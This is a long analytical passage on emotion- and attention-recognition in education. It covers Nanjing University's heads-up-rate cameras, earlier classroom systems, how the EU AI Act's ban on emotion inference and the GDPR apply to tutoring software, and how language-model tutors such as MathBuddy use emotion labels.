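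Culture affects how people label facial expressions as well as how they make them. In the 2002 meta-analysis, averaged across the six emotions, people gave posed faces the expected label about 79% of the time when the faces came from their own culture, but only about 68% of the time when they came from another. The gap was larger for fear than for happiness. If most of the raters for a training set come from one cultural group, the program will probably learn less accurate labels for people from other groups.

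Separate results will not reveal this if the same raters also label the test data. If raters tend to see anger in the neutral faces of Black students, a program that copies them will make the same mistake, but its answers will be marked correct, and it may look equally accurate for every group. It would be better to compare the program's output with students' own reports, or to test whether its anger scores differ between students who are making the same facial movements.

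Faces also differ physically. Some people lack certain facial muscles, and some have features that resemble a scowl even at rest. Barrett and colleagues cite research showing that people with such features look angrier to others, and that defendants whose faces seem untrustworthy receive harsher sentences. An AI tutor could repeatedly label a student whose resting face resembles a scowl as "frustrated", whatever she felt.

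Autistic students have particular reason to be wary of emotion-inference software. Treatment programmes often teach autistic people to recognise the standard expressions, but Barrett and colleagues report that the training does not transfer well to real life. Software built on the same expressions may work no better at inferring the emotions of an autistic student whose face moves in less typical ways. A program that treats looking away as boredom could also penalise a student who concentrates better without eye contact.

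Asking students how they feel, instead of inferring it from a camera, does not help everyone. People with alexithymia have difficulty putting their emotions into words, so their own reports may also be unreliable. A tutor could ask these students something easier to answer, such as whether they want a hint, another example or a break.

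## Classroom cameras that score attention

In early November 2026, students at Nanjing University objected to a new "smart classroom" system whose cameras could calculate a "heads-up rate", the share of students in a room whose heads are raised. Reportedly, the system scores behaviour, not emotion, but administrators want the score because they take it as a sign of attention, which is a mental state. The score also goes to administrators, whereas an AI tutor uses its estimate of a student's mental state to help that student.

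### What Nanjing University bought

The public argument mixed two kinds of evidence, the university's procurement documents and a screenshot that spread online.

According to the documents, the contract was worth 31.52 million yuan (over $4 million) and covered 113 public classrooms on the university's Xianlin campus. Time Weekly's *Nanjing University's Smart Classrooms Do Not Collect Faces* (2026) counted eight uses of the word "face" in the technical requirements, including a database of facial features, and three of "heads-up rate". The university ordered 115 media units with built-in algorithms for face detection, face recognition and the heads-up rate, at 7,000 yuan each, or about 2.6% of the contract in total. Other items could also detect or recognise faces, but adding such functions to a general upgrade of screens and microphones evidently costs little.

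The screenshot is weaker evidence. According to China Digital Times' *Translations* (2026), it shows a lecture hall with 95 of 159 expected students present (59.75%) and a heads-up rate of 92.63%, which matches 88 of the 95. It also lists 70 students as late, which would be almost three-quarters of those present, so some of the counts may be wrong. Nanjing University (2026) said in its statement of 4 November that the picture was a personal screenshot from online supervision at its Suzhou campus in May. If so, it cannot show what the Xianlin cameras did.

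| | Procurement documents | Screenshot | University's statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attendance | AI headcount required | 59.75% | Pilot planned this term |
| Heads-up rate | Required | 92.63% | "No longer" counted |
| Face recognition | Required | Not shown | Not used in teaching "without authorisation" |
| Flagging "sensitive words" | Reported only by China Digital Times | Not shown | Not mentioned |

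China Digital Times also reports that the system can track whether a lecturer is standing, sitting or walking. It cites the bid information and the screenshot together as evidence of these abilities. The flagged words would be the most alarming feature because they concern what people say in class, but they are the least certain. Time Weekly's account of the tender does not mention them.

Jimu News' *Nanjing University's Smart Classrooms Cause Controversy* (2026) asked whether "no longer" in the university's statement meant that the system had been counting raised heads until then. The statement does not give a date or explain who could authorise face recognition. It denies that attendance would affect students' marks. According to Wang Xuanhui's *Nanjing University Responds to the "Smart Classroom" Controversy* (2026), a teacher had told a class that it would, and that poor attendance could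 cancel an exam result.

A national platform for correcting rumours about education defended the university, arguing that people had mistaken technical options in a tender for functions in use, according to Beijing News' *Do "Smart Classrooms" Invade Students' Privacy?* (2026). The distinction is fair, and no public evidence shows that the Xianlin cameras ever recognised a face. But the university can turn on a function it already owns without another tender, and students would have no obvious way of knowing.

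### From head angle to attention

Systems of this kind generally work as follows:

1. Software finds each head or face in the camera's picture.
2. It estimates how far the head tilts up or down and turns left or right.
3. It counts the head as "up" if the angle passes a threshold.
4. It divides the number of raised heads by the number of students present.
5. An administrator reads the result as the share of students who are paying attention.

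Better cameras and software can reduce errors in the first four steps. Xu Gaoming, a professor at Changzhou University, points out in Guangming Daily's *What Yardstick Does University Teaching Need?* (2026) that students in the back rows occupy few pixels in a wide-angle picture, and that lighting and obstructions also interfere. But no camera can fix errors in the last step, because students look up and down for reasons that have little to do with attention.

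Suppose a class has 100 students. While the lecturer explains an idea, 60 of them follow, and 90% of those look up. Half of the other 40 also look up. The lecturer then sets a written exercise, and 80 students work on it, with only 10% of them looking up at any moment. Half of the remaining 20 stare ahead:

| | Attentive, head up | Attentive, head down | Inattentive, head up | Inattentive, head down | Heads-up rate |
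|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | 54 | 6 | 20 | 20 | 74% |
| Exercise | 8 | 72 | 10 | 10 | 18% |

Between the explanation and the exercise, attention rises by a third, but the score falls from 74% to 18%. During the explanation, 20 of the 74 students with raised heads are thinking about something else, and during the exercise, 72 of the 82 students with lowered heads are working.

*What Can the "Heads-Up Rate" in University Classes Show?* (Liu Hong, 2026) makes the same point about real classes, where students may listen, annotate a text, solve a problem and talk to a neighbour within an hour. When everyone is looking down, the lecturer knows whether she has just set an exercise, but an administrator who sees only the percentage doesn't. Averaging over a term would remove some of the noise, but a course with many exercises would still score lower than one with none.

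Guangming Daily reports two error rates, both second-hand. A review of 104 studies published between 2000 and 2022 found an average false-detection rate of 41.5% for face and behaviour recognition in real classrooms, though it covers many older systems. One university's own test of the heads-up rate found a misjudgement rate of about 12%, mainly because the system treated students taking notes as inattentive. The camera had measured the angle of their heads correctly, but the university had wrongly taken a lowered head as a sign of inattention.

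### Earlier systems that claimed to read emotions

In 2018, Hangzhou No. 11 High School in eastern China installed what it called a "smart classroom behaviour management system", made by the surveillance company Hikvision. Three cameras above the blackboard sorted students' expressions into seven types, including happy, sad, angry and scared, according to Bailiwick Express. The system used these expressions to record how much students enjoyed a class. The school said the system also supervised teachers, according to the South China Morning Post. Bailiwick Express describes cameras in a single classroom, while The China Project's *No sleeping in class* reports them in every classroom.

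The school's principal praised the cameras as "insightful eyes". In the Los Angeles Times article *At this Chinese school, Big Brother was watching students*, a tenth-grader said most of his classmates wanted to get rid of them. Educators in China criticised the school for relying on an unproven system. Caixin Global's *Pilot Programs Are Spying on Kids in the Classroom* (2019) described the system as still in use the following April, after the first wave of criticism.

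The Hong Kong start-up Find Solution AI sold 4 Little Trees, a program that used the camera on a child's own computer or tablet to look for signs of happiness, sadness, anger, surprise and fear during lessons and homework. These closely matched the basic emotions that Barrett and colleagues had found could not be reliably inferred from facial expressions, and left out boredom and confusion. CNN reported in 2021 that the number of schools using the program had grown from 34 to 83 in a year, while the pandemic kept many children at home. It is unclear what happened to the program later.

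The news site Protocol reported in April 2022 that Intel had developed software to detect boredom, distraction and confusion from students' faces and their use of the lesson material. Intel's partner on the project, Classroom Technologies, was exploring whether to add the software to Class, its teaching software that ran on top of Zoom. Teachers had a real need for such information because they cannot easily see how a class is reacting on Zoom, particularly when students turn their cameras off. Privacy campaigners immediately criticized the plan, and the software does not appear to have become a regular part of Class.

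Later Chinese projects made more modest claims. According to Time Weekly, China Pharmaceutical University, also in Nanjing, tried face recognition for attendance and discipline in 2019. An education ministry official responded that schools should be very cautious with the technology and that its use needed limits. Nanjing's system counted students, and Nanchang University bought cameras in 2024 to catch students sleeping or using their phones.

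A camera's count of raised heads is easier to check than a reading of sadness, but the difference nearly disappears once somebody labels the result "engagement". Hangzhou's system counted "focused" as an expression alongside "happy" and "bored", and the observers who label emotions for tutoring research include engaged concentration among the states they record. If a dashboard shows that 26% of a class is "disengaged", a teacher will probably read that as boredom, whether the software examined eyebrows or neck angle. The label may still matter in law, because the European Union's ban covers inferring emotions.

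### The case for counting heads

Chinese universities were judging classes by how many students were looking up before they had software to count them. At Wuhan University's School of Urban Design, attendance and the heads-up rate make up 30% of the general assessment of teaching quality, according to China News Weekly's *Students Only Look Up When the Talk Turns to Friends and Dating* (2026). Elsewhere, inspectors walk into lectures and judge by eye. A camera at least applies the same rule to every class and can cover all of them, not just the few an inspector visits. Guangming Daily found that universities also want records for official teaching audits and early warning of classes that are going badly.

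The strongest argument for these cameras is attendance. A philosophy lecturer with 50 to 100 students per class told China News Weekly that his electronic sign-in had shown three students missing, but an inspector's roll call found ten. The inspector suggested taking attendance three times per lecture, which would have used up teaching time. A camera could count the students in seconds, but this only requires software that counts people, without recognising their faces or measuring where they look.

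The evidence that cameras improve teaching is much weaker. In *Why Rely on Surveillance to Make Students Look Up?*, He Tao (2026) mentions a university's claim that its system raised attendance by 16% and students' attention by 14%. The attendance figure could easily be true. But if the university measured attention by counting raised heads, the attention figure shows only that more students looked up.

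The philosophy lecturer estimates that about 10% of his students keep their heads up throughout a class. He says he isn't worried, because the most popular teacher when he was a student had about the same rate. His university's software can alert him that someone is holding a phone sideways to play a game, but it cannot detect whether a student with a laptop is taking notes, so he still has to go and look.

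The harm a bad score does depends on how it is used. Xu says that most universities treat the figures as background information and do not link them directly to teachers' pay or promotion. An associate professor at a Shaanxi university with cameras in all its multimedia classrooms told China News Weekly that the data affected neither teachers' assessments nor students' marks. But Gao Ming, a researcher at Liaoning University, told Guangming Daily that other universities give the figures considerable weight in deciding who may lead a course. Some systems also warn administrators when a teacher arrives late or takes a phone call, which gives universities power over staff as well as students.

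### Performing for the camera

Students can raise their heads without paying more attention. Gao describes teachers telling a class to look up because inspectors have arrived, and students lifting their heads as a camera sweeps past. In *Why the Public Is So Sensitive About the "Heads-Up Rate"*, Ma Xiaolong (2026) recalls a case from before the Nanjing dispute, in which a 2025 magazine investigation reported that students had been told to keep their heads up because cameras were filming.

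Suppose the inattentive students in the invented class above learn to look up as often as the attentive ones during the explanation. The heads-up rate rises from 74% to 90%, but the same 60 students are following. The score also no longer helps identify who is attentive, because a raised head is equally likely in both groups. An attentive student may be worse off too, if she stops taking notes to look attentive.

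Cameras can also change students' behaviour in ways teachers would welcome. A Hangzhou student said he used to nap or read other things in classes he disliked, but no longer dared to after the cameras arrived. The China Project cites a report that students there had become more focused. These are anecdotes, and the school had an interest in favourable ones. Still, they fit the better evidence from the trial of Lumilo, the teachers' glasses, in which students gamed the maths program less. A student who stops napping may well learn more, but a university would have to compare exam results in classes with and without cameras to find out, because the heads-up rate would rise whether or not students learned more.

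### Consent in a shared room

Students cannot perform for a camera they do not know about, so keeping it secret improves the measurement but is less ethical. Caixin Global describes a boy telling his classmates, who had not known they were being monitored, what the camera behind them could do. One wanted to smash it, and another hushed him in case it was recording. In Hangzhou the students knew, but nobody had asked them or their parents for consent, according to a Los Angeles Times passage quoted in IPVM's *Los Angeles Times Criticize Hikvision's Classroom Behavior Management System*. Students in Nanjing also told reporters that their university had not consulted them.

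Time Weekly argues that Chinese privacy law requires more. Under Article 26 of the Personal Information Protection Law, cameras and identification devices in public places must be necessary for public security, and organisations may use the images for other purposes only with each person's separate consent. Checking attendance does not serve public security, but the argument depends on treating a lecture hall as a public place. It is strongest for face recognition, which identifies people. A count of raised heads need not identify anyone, though the camera still has to film the students.

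In *Mapping Facial Recognition in Schools* (November 2026), Privacy International doubts that consent can work in schools at all. Children generally cannot give it legally, and parents are in a weak position to refuse a school. University students are adults, but they depend on the institution for their marks. Teachers may accept the cameras for fear of losing their jobs.

The same map cites reports of facial recognition in nearly 1,000 schools in China and more than 60 institutions in Russia. A planned attendance system in the Indian state of Karnataka would cover more than 52,000 schools and connect to the database that verifies who receives free midday meals. These figures cover facial recognition for any purpose, including opening doors, so they do not show how many schools score attention. They could also miss systems that count raised heads without identifying anyone. New York State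 has banned facial recognition in schools, and in 2024 the UN's special rapporteur on the right to education recommended that all countries ban it there.

Families often learn about the cameras only after installation, according to Privacy International, and in Serbia investigators had to find them through procurement records. China's rumour-correcting platform defended Nanjing University but says universities should tell students beforehand what a system can do, how they will use the data and whether there is an alternative. Offering an alternative is hard in a lecture hall. A student can cover the camera on her own laptop, but if one student out of 95 refuses to let a room camera analyse her, the university has to mask her in the picture, move her out of view or switch the analysis off for everyone.

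## The European Union's ban on emotion recognition in education

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) of the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and education institutions. The article makes exceptions for medical and safety reasons but not for consent, so a university could not make an emotion-reading camera legal by getting every student to agree to it.

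The article is a single sentence, so schools and companies depend heavily on guidelines that the European Commission published two days after the ban took effect. *Prohibited practices*, a page on this part of the Act from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, describes the guidelines as non-binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could disagree with them. But the guidelines include many examples from education, and national regulators will probably follow them.

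### What the ban covers

The ban applies both to the company that sells an emotion detector and to the school that uses it. It is less clear what happens when emotion detection is a minor feature of a product bought for something else. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, a legal analysis by a think tank, describes this as unsettled and mentions exam-monitoring software that also identifies emotions. The Commission's guidelines settle part of the question. A university may track students' eyes during an online exam to see whether they are looking at forbidden notes, but it breaks the law if it also uses the tracker to detect anxiety.

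It is less clear whether the ban covers selling software with an emotion feature that nobody has switched on. A footnote in the Commission's guidelines suggests that it covers any product that can infer emotions when it goes on the market. The Commission is very unlikely to have intended this, but read literally, the footnote would stop companies from selling schools almost any general AI model that accepts images, because a user can usually ask such a model whether the student in a photograph looks bored.

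The article refers to systems that "infer" emotions, but the Commission interprets the ban as also covering systems that identify them. Under this interpretation, a company could not avoid the ban by saying that its software merely recognises emotions. In the Commission's terms, software identifies an emotion by matching a face or voice to a pattern programmed in advance, and infers one by working it out, for instance with machine learning. *Teaching without emotions*, a legal commentary, adds that identifying and inferring are hard to separate once someone treats the output as a sign of what a student feels.

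The Act's recitals, numbered paragraphs that explain its purpose, give examples of states that count as emotions. *Recital 18 Emotion recognition system*, on the website ai-act-law.eu, lists eleven, including happiness, anger, shame and amusement. The list omits boredom, confusion, frustration and anxiety, but it is not exhaustive and the Commission reads it broadly. The Commission's examples of banned uses include inferring students' interest and attention, and measuring employees' boredom. The Commission does not mention confusion. A company could argue that confusion falls outside the ban because researchers disagree about whether it is an emotion, but that argument looks weak if even attention is covered.

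The ban does not cover physical states such as pain and fatigue, or expressions and gestures that anyone can see. Software may record that a student smiled, but it may not infer from the smile that she is happy. The exclusion of fatigue could cause problems in a classroom, because drooping eyelids can be a sign of either tiredness or boredom. A company could keep the same detector and change the label from "bored" to "tired". The Commission warns against similarly renaming emotions as "attitudes", and a court would probably consider how the school used the label.

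The same distinction would matter for a system like Nanjing University's. Counting raised heads only detects a visible movement, so the ban would not apply to the count itself. Presenting the count as the share of students paying attention comes much closer to the Commission's example of a banned use. Reporting only a class average might not avoid the ban. The guidelines exclude crowd-control systems that measure the general noise and mood of a place, but treat counting angry faces as inferring the emotions of individuals.

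The Commission interprets the ban in Article 5(1)(f) as covering only inferences from biometric data. The article does not use the word "biometric". The Commission takes this limit from the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system, which covers only such inferences. The Act defines biometric data as personal data produced by technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. The guidelines include faces, voices, posture, gestures, eye movements, heartbeats, brain activity and the way a person types, but exclude the content of written text.

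This definition is broader than the one in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), under which data count as biometric only if they allow or confirm a person's unique identification. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that, according to another recital, the Act's definition should be interpreted in the light of the GDPR's. Under the narrower definition, the ban would not cover a camera that detected boredom but could not tell one student from another. The Commission uses the broader definition, which seems the better reading, since the harm to a student does not depend on whether the software can identify her.

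"Education institutions" covers public and private institutions at all levels, including vocational schools and continuing education, whether they teach online or in person. The ban also covers applicants, so a university may not read their emotions during an admissions interview. It protects teachers too, because a school is their workplace. The system in Hangzhou that read students' expressions and supervised their teachers would have been a problem under the education rule, and also under the workplace rule if it had read the teachers' emotions.

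### Medical and safety exceptions

The Commission interprets both exceptions narrowly. A therapeutic use must involve a medical device with a CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that it meets EU requirements. The guidelines allow emotion recognition that helps autistic students or makes lessons more accessible to blind or deaf students. They do not allow schools to use it to monitor general wellbeing, motivation or satisfaction with learning, or to look for burnout or depression. Excluding depression is surprising because it is a medical condition, but the Commission apparently wants to permit treatment of individuals without letting schools screen everyone.

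The safety exception covers protecting life and health, not preventing theft or fraud. An employer may detect stress or poor concentration in someone working with dangerous machines or chemicals, but may not use the results to judge that person's performance. The same reasoning could cover a vocational student at a lathe, although the guidelines do not discuss that case. They classify software as emotion recognition if it infers from a student's voice or gestures that he is furious and about to become violent, but they do not make clear whether the safety exception would permit such software. This question mostly does not arise for software that scans students' writing for signs of crisis, because text is not biometric data.

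An institution that relies on either exception must also show that a less intrusive method would not work, limit how long it uses the system and on whom, and prevent the data from being used for anything else. These conditions would rule out many classroom uses, since a teacher can often ask the student instead.

### Seven designs

The table shows how the ban applies to seven kinds of software. The first six entries are for software that a school requires students to use for ordinary lessons. "Not banned" means only that Article 5(1)(f) does not apply.

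| Design | Result | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Webcam that detects boredom | Banned | It infers interest or attention from the face |
| Voice tutor that hears frustration | Banned if it analyses the sound of the voice; unclear if it uses only a transcript | Voice is biometric, while written text is not |
| Detector based on typing rhythm | Banned | The guidelines name keystrokes as biometric data |
| Detector based only on right and wrong answers | Not banned | Answers are not biometric data |
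| Chatbot that reads typed messages | Not banned | The guidelines exclude text |
| "How do you feel?" button | Not banned | The student reports the feeling herself |
| Webcam tutoring app sold to families | Not banned at home; banned if a school requires it; unclear if a school only recommends it | The ban covers education institutions |

The voice tutor is hard to classify because speech contains both sound and words. UNC-ITSpoke, the physics tutor that responded to uncertainty, analysed both. A company could discard the sound and analyse only a transcript, which would make the tutor more like a chatbot. But SCoT-DC's cues for uncertainty included long pauses and "um", and a transcript that recorded these would preserve part of how the student spoke. It is also unclear whether being unsure of an answer counts as an emotion.

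Click logs raise a similar problem. The detectors built for ASSISTments use how long students pause and when they ask for hints, as well as whether their answers are right. The Commission describes behavioural biometrics as the characteristic movements and motor skills of a person doing a task. A forty-second gap between answers does not fit that description well, but hundreds of precisely timed clicks begin to resemble a typing rhythm. The ban probably does not cover most sensor-free detectors, but the guidelines leave this unresolved.

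If so, the ban still lets affect-aware tutors use many of their most useful signals, including dialogue logs like AutoTutor's, but it protects students unevenly. A school is barred from using a webcam to label a student "bored", but it may be able to record the same label in her file based on her clicks, even though click detectors are not very accurate either.

The Commission's example for the last row is a language-learning app that recognises emotions. People may use it on their own, but an education institution may not require its students to. It is less clear whether the ban applies when a teacher only recommends the app, or when a school pays for licences that students are free to ignore. Private tutoring companies are also hard to classify. The guidelines describe education institutions as normally accredited and often able to award certificates, so a company that is not accredited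 and awards no certificates might be outside the ban, even if it teaches the same subjects to the same students.

A company might also argue that its webcam maths tutor should be allowed on the same terms as role-play. The guidelines allow emotion recognition in role-play, for instance to train actors or teachers, if the results cannot affect anyone's evaluation or certification. The company could point out that maths tutoring is also for learning, and that its tutor could use the estimate of boredom only to choose the next exercise, delete it immediately and never show it to a teacher.

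The Commission allows emotion recognition in role-play for actors, probably because an actor's expression is part of the skill she is practising, while a maths student's is not. This is already a generous reading, since the article has no exception for role-play or private use. Processing the video on the student's own device, as the Moodle system that Luján-Mora describes does, would not avoid the ban either, because the software still infers an emotion from a face.

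### Emotions and intentions

The Act's definition of an emotion recognition system covers systems that infer "emotions or intentions", but Article 5(1)(f) mentions only emotions. Software could be built to infer from a student's face whether she intends to cheat or drop out, without labeling her emotions.

Recital 44, which explains the ban, warns that systems inferring "emotions or intentions" from biometric data may discriminate, but its sentence calling for a ban refers only to people's emotional state. The Future of Privacy Forum concludes that the ban seems to leave out intentions, partly because it mistakenly finds no mention of them in the recital. The Commission's guidelines read the ban as covering both emotions and intentions. The Dutch data protection authority also read it that way when it asked for comments in 2024, according to EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information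 Center* (2024).

Including intentions would make the ban harder to evade, because predicting that a student is about to give up is not very different from judging that she is discouraged. But courts may be reluctant to add a word that legislators left out, especially when the penalties are large. A careful school would assume that the ban covers intentions, even though a company challenging a fine would argue otherwise. Dropout predictions based on exam results or clicks generally fall outside the ban because they do not use biometric data.

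### Would better accuracy make the ban unnecessary?

*Recital 44* of the Act contains two arguments for the ban. One is that the science is weak. People express emotions differently across cultures and situations, so the systems have "limited reliability", lack specificity and do not generalise well. Reliability, specificity and generalisability are three of the four conditions that Barrett and colleagues set for reading emotions from faces, and the Commission's guidelines cite an article about their review. The other is that schools and employers have power over the people they monitor, and that such intrusive systems could lead to unfair treatment.

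The objection about weak science would not apply to a detector that was always right, but it could make the imbalance of power worse. A student who finds history boring can currently hide it by looking interested. With a perfect detector, she could not hide her boredom from the teacher who marks her essays.

The law has no accuracy threshold, so even a perfect detector would be illegal. Only legislators could change that, and they may have the opportunity because the Act requires ongoing review of the list of banned practices.

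Marda and Jakubowska, of the campaign groups ARTICLE 19 and European Digital Rights, argue that emotion recognition is scientifically dubious and would be incompatible with human rights even if it were accurate. The EU's data protection bodies also wanted a wider ban. In a joint opinion on the draft Act, they called inferring people's emotions "highly undesirable" and asked for a general ban with exceptions for certain uses, such as health and research.

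There is a reasonable case against the ban. The recital links the risk of discrimination to the systems' unreliability, so that risk should shrink if the systems improve. Teachers already judge whether students are bored, and they can be biased too. If a detector did this more fairly than teachers, and students learned more as a result, the ban would deprive students of help. So far, trials of affect-aware tutors give little reason to think students are losing much, but better systems could change that.

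The scope of the ban suggests that the argument about power was decisive. A detector that misreads students' faces will also misread shoppers' faces, yet the Act allows shops to use it on their customers. The Commission's role-play example supports this reading, since it depends on whether the results can affect a student's evaluation, regardless of whether they are correct. Caso (2025), in *In the name of security (against science)*, criticises the ban's narrow scope, arguing that if legislators had serious doubts about the science, they should have extended the ban beyond a few settings.

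Legislators who wanted to permit accurate detectors would also have to decide what accuracy means. A program can match observers' labels well but students' own reports badly, and a company would naturally submit the better figure. The argument from power is therefore a better basis for the ban, because it does not depend on how detectors perform on the next benchmark or which labels that benchmark uses.

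### The GDPR and Budapest Bank

The GDPR applies to all personal data, including the clicks and typed messages that the emotion ban leaves out. Its accuracy principle requires organisations to take reasonable steps to correct or delete personal data that are wrong.

This principle is hard for an emotion detector to satisfy. If a school used the frustration detector from the earlier example and recorded a student as "frustrated" after each alert, most of those entries would be false. The school could instead record that the software had estimated a 16% chance of frustration, which would be accurate but of little use to anyone reading the file.

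A student whose record labelled her bored could say that she had been concentrating, but she could not prove it. The fairest response would be to accept her word, or to delete the label if the school could not support it. But regulators might treat the label as an accurate record of the software's estimate, and the accuracy principle would then give her little protection.

The GDPR also does not list emotions among the special categories of data, such as health data, that get extra protection. But in 2022 the Hungarian data protection authority applied the GDPR to Budapest Bank, which had used AI to analyse the emotions of customers and employees from their voices. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the authority found that the bank had breached several of the GDPR's principles, fined it, and ordered it to stop analysing emotions in this way.

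Two parts of the decision are relevant to schools. The authority treated the voice data as ordinary personal data, so its reasoning did not depend on the data being biometric, and a regulator could apply it to a tutor that infers emotions from text. The authority also said that the bank had to weigh its employees' interests separately from its customers' because employees are in a subordinate position, and students are in a similar position. But a Hungarian decision about a bank does not bind regulators elsewhere, and a school would have different reasons for analysing emotions.

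### Rules for systems outside the ban

A webcam tutoring app that families use at home may be legal, but the Act classifies it as high-risk because it recognises emotions from biometric data. According to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, a summary for education-technology companies, the provider of a high-risk system must manage risks, check the quality of its training data, make human oversight possible and meet standards of accuracy. The app must also comply with other parts of the Act, including a separate ban on exploiting people's vulnerabilities.

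An AI tutor can be high-risk under the Act without inferring emotions. The Act lists AI that evaluates learning outcomes as high-risk, including when the results steer a student's learning. A tutor that assesses a student's algebra and chooses her next lesson could therefore be covered.

According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a company cannot avoid these rules just by adding human review, such as having a teacher approve each decision. A company can claim an exemption for some limited uses, such as a narrow procedural task, but not if the system profiles people. Software that records when each student seems bored would probably count as profiling.

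The high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for these uses, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Parliament approved the amendment on 16 June and the Council on 29 June, and it took effect on 27 July. It added bans on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, but left the ban on inferring emotions unchanged.

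A high-risk system on the market before December 2027 has to comply with the high-risk rules only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A company that launched a webcam tutor for families in 2027 could therefore avoid the rules as long as it made no significant design changes. Tutoring software changes often, so how long this lasts will depend on which updates count as significant. The emotion ban is not delayed and applies to both old and new systems.

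An organisation that uses a permitted emotion recognition system must inform the people exposed to it. This duty was not postponed, and the law firm Cobalt notes that the Act's transparency rules have applied since 2 August 2026.

Like the ban, this duty does not cover a chatbot that infers frustration from typed messages, because the Act counts a system as emotion recognition only if it uses biometric data. The chatbot's provider must make sure students know they are talking to an AI, but this part of the Act does not require anyone to tell them that the AI is estimating how they feel. They may have to learn that from a privacy notice written to comply with the GDPR.

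### Fines and enforcement

Breaking the emotion ban can lead to a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two amounts. A start-up with a turnover of €10 million could therefore be fined at most €700,000, and a large company with a turnover of €2 billion at most €140 million.

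Companies slightly too large to count as small or medium-sized face the highest maximum fine relative to their size. The 2026 amendment gave these "small mid-caps" the lower maximum for lesser offences, but not for banned practices. A company with a turnover of €100 million could in theory be fined €35 million, more than a third of its turnover, although the Act also requires penalties to be proportionate. Each country decides how far its public bodies can be fined, so a state school may face a smaller fine than the company that sold it the software.

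National authorities have been able to enforce the ban since 2 August 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Under the 2026 amendment, the Commission's AI Office alone supervises a provider that makes both a general-purpose model and the system built on it. The AI Office would therefore usually supervise a tutor that a large AI company built on its own model and sold to schools, while a national authority would supervise one that a small company built on another company's model.

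A European regulator stopped the use of emotion recognition in the Budapest Bank case, but that case relied on the GDPR and predates the Act. Enforcing the ban in schools may be harder, because a camera used to infer boredom looks the same as one used to record lectures. Students and parents can complain to a national authority, but they first have to know what the software is doing.

### The same camera in China

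China has no comparable ban. Even if the privacy-law argument against Nanjing University's cameras is right, the university could still use them on students who gave their separate consent. A European university that used the same cameras to infer students' attention would break the law even if every student had consented.

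## Language-model tutors that read emotions from text

The European ban does not cover typed messages, and language models have made it much easier to estimate how a student feels from them. If a student had typed "I'm stupid, I'll never get this" to the original AutoTutor, the program would have compared the sentence with its script of expected answers and found a poor match. A tutor built on a language model will usually reassure her and suggest a smaller step, even if its developers did not add an emotion detector.

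Unlike older affect-aware tutors, a language model can reply to a student's message without first producing an emotion label that anyone can inspect. Its reply still depends on how the student seems to feel, and it would supply a label if asked, but this may not strictly count as emotion inference because the model can reply without stating what the student feels.

Students' messages to general-purpose chatbots contain plenty of evidence of their emotions. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) quotes undergraduates typing "thats still wrong" and "THis IS NOT rght". Such messages were among the strongest signs that a student was about to stop using the chatbot.

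A model that can label an emotion may still make little use of it. In *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It*, Luo, Lu and Salam (2026) gave eight models that accept speech the same questions in neutral and frustrated wording. When asked about the speaker's tone, the models recognised the frustrated wording in 40% to 75% of recordings, but the wording changed their accuracy on the questions by less than four percentage points. This is mostly good for tutoring, since an irritated student should get equally accurate maths. The result does not show whether a tutor should also change how it teaches.

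### MathBuddy: from a label to a teaching strategy

Kar, Böss and colleagues (2025), in *MathBuddy*, describe a maths tutor that does use explicit emotion labels. One program classifies the student's typed messages and another classifies her face on a webcam. The tutor then reduces both results to three categories:

| | From text | From the face |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Engaged | Happy |
| Neutral | Neutral | Neutral, surprised |
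| Negative | Bored | Sad, angry, fearful, disgusted |

The face program may detect several expressions between two messages. MathBuddy multiplies the duration of each by a weight that halves for every 120 seconds since the expression, then picks the category with the highest total. A ten-second smile that ended four minutes ago scores 10 × 0.25 = 2.5, so three seconds of apparent sadness just now, which score about 3, would outweigh it.

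When MathBuddy combines emotion labels from text and face, it always chooses a positive or negative label over a neutral one. If one label is positive and the other negative, it uses the one with higher confidence. A low-confidence "sad" from the webcam therefore overrides a high-confidence "neutral" from the text.

This rule had predictable results when 30 people tried the tutor and then corrected its labels. MathBuddy correctly labelled 98% of the negative moments but only 15% of the neutral ones, and 43% of its negative labels were wrong. Overall, 60% of its labels matched the participants' own. The true agreement may be lower, because people asked to correct a label may let a doubtful one stand.

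The tutor puts the combined label and the whole conversation into the language model's prompt. The prompt says to challenge students whose emotion is positive and motivate those whose emotion is negative. The paper is inconsistent about neutral students, since one passage says to motivate them and the printed prompt says to challenge them. The prompt also counts confusion as negative, although neither detector can report it and a confused student may need time or an explanation more than motivation.

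The paper's headline result, a "massive 23 point performance gain", comes from a test on 327 existing tutoring conversations, with no webcam or live students. A reward model, which is software trained to score replies, compared each new reply with the one in the data set. Replies from LearnLM, Google's model for teaching, scored higher 59% of the time with the ordinary prompt and 82% with the emotion-aware one. With a prompt that described good tutoring in more detail, the figure was 46% with or without emotions.

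LearnLM's 3-point gain is a rise from 0.85 to 0.88 in its average score across eight qualities, such as locating the student's mistake and not giving away the answer. Four language models voted on whether each reply had these qualities. Their votes correlated only moderately with human judgments, at 0.48 for the tutor's tone.

It is unclear how much emotion detection contributed to either gain. In a test with a smaller model, adding only emotion information lowered the win rate from 28% to 21%, but adding both emotion information and instructions about how to respond raised it to 37%. The prompts printed for these tests have a space for the conversation but none for a detected emotion. The researchers may have written the labels into the conversation, or the language model may have judged the emotions itself. A comparison with a model instructed to motivate or challenge students at random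 would help show whether the labels mattered.

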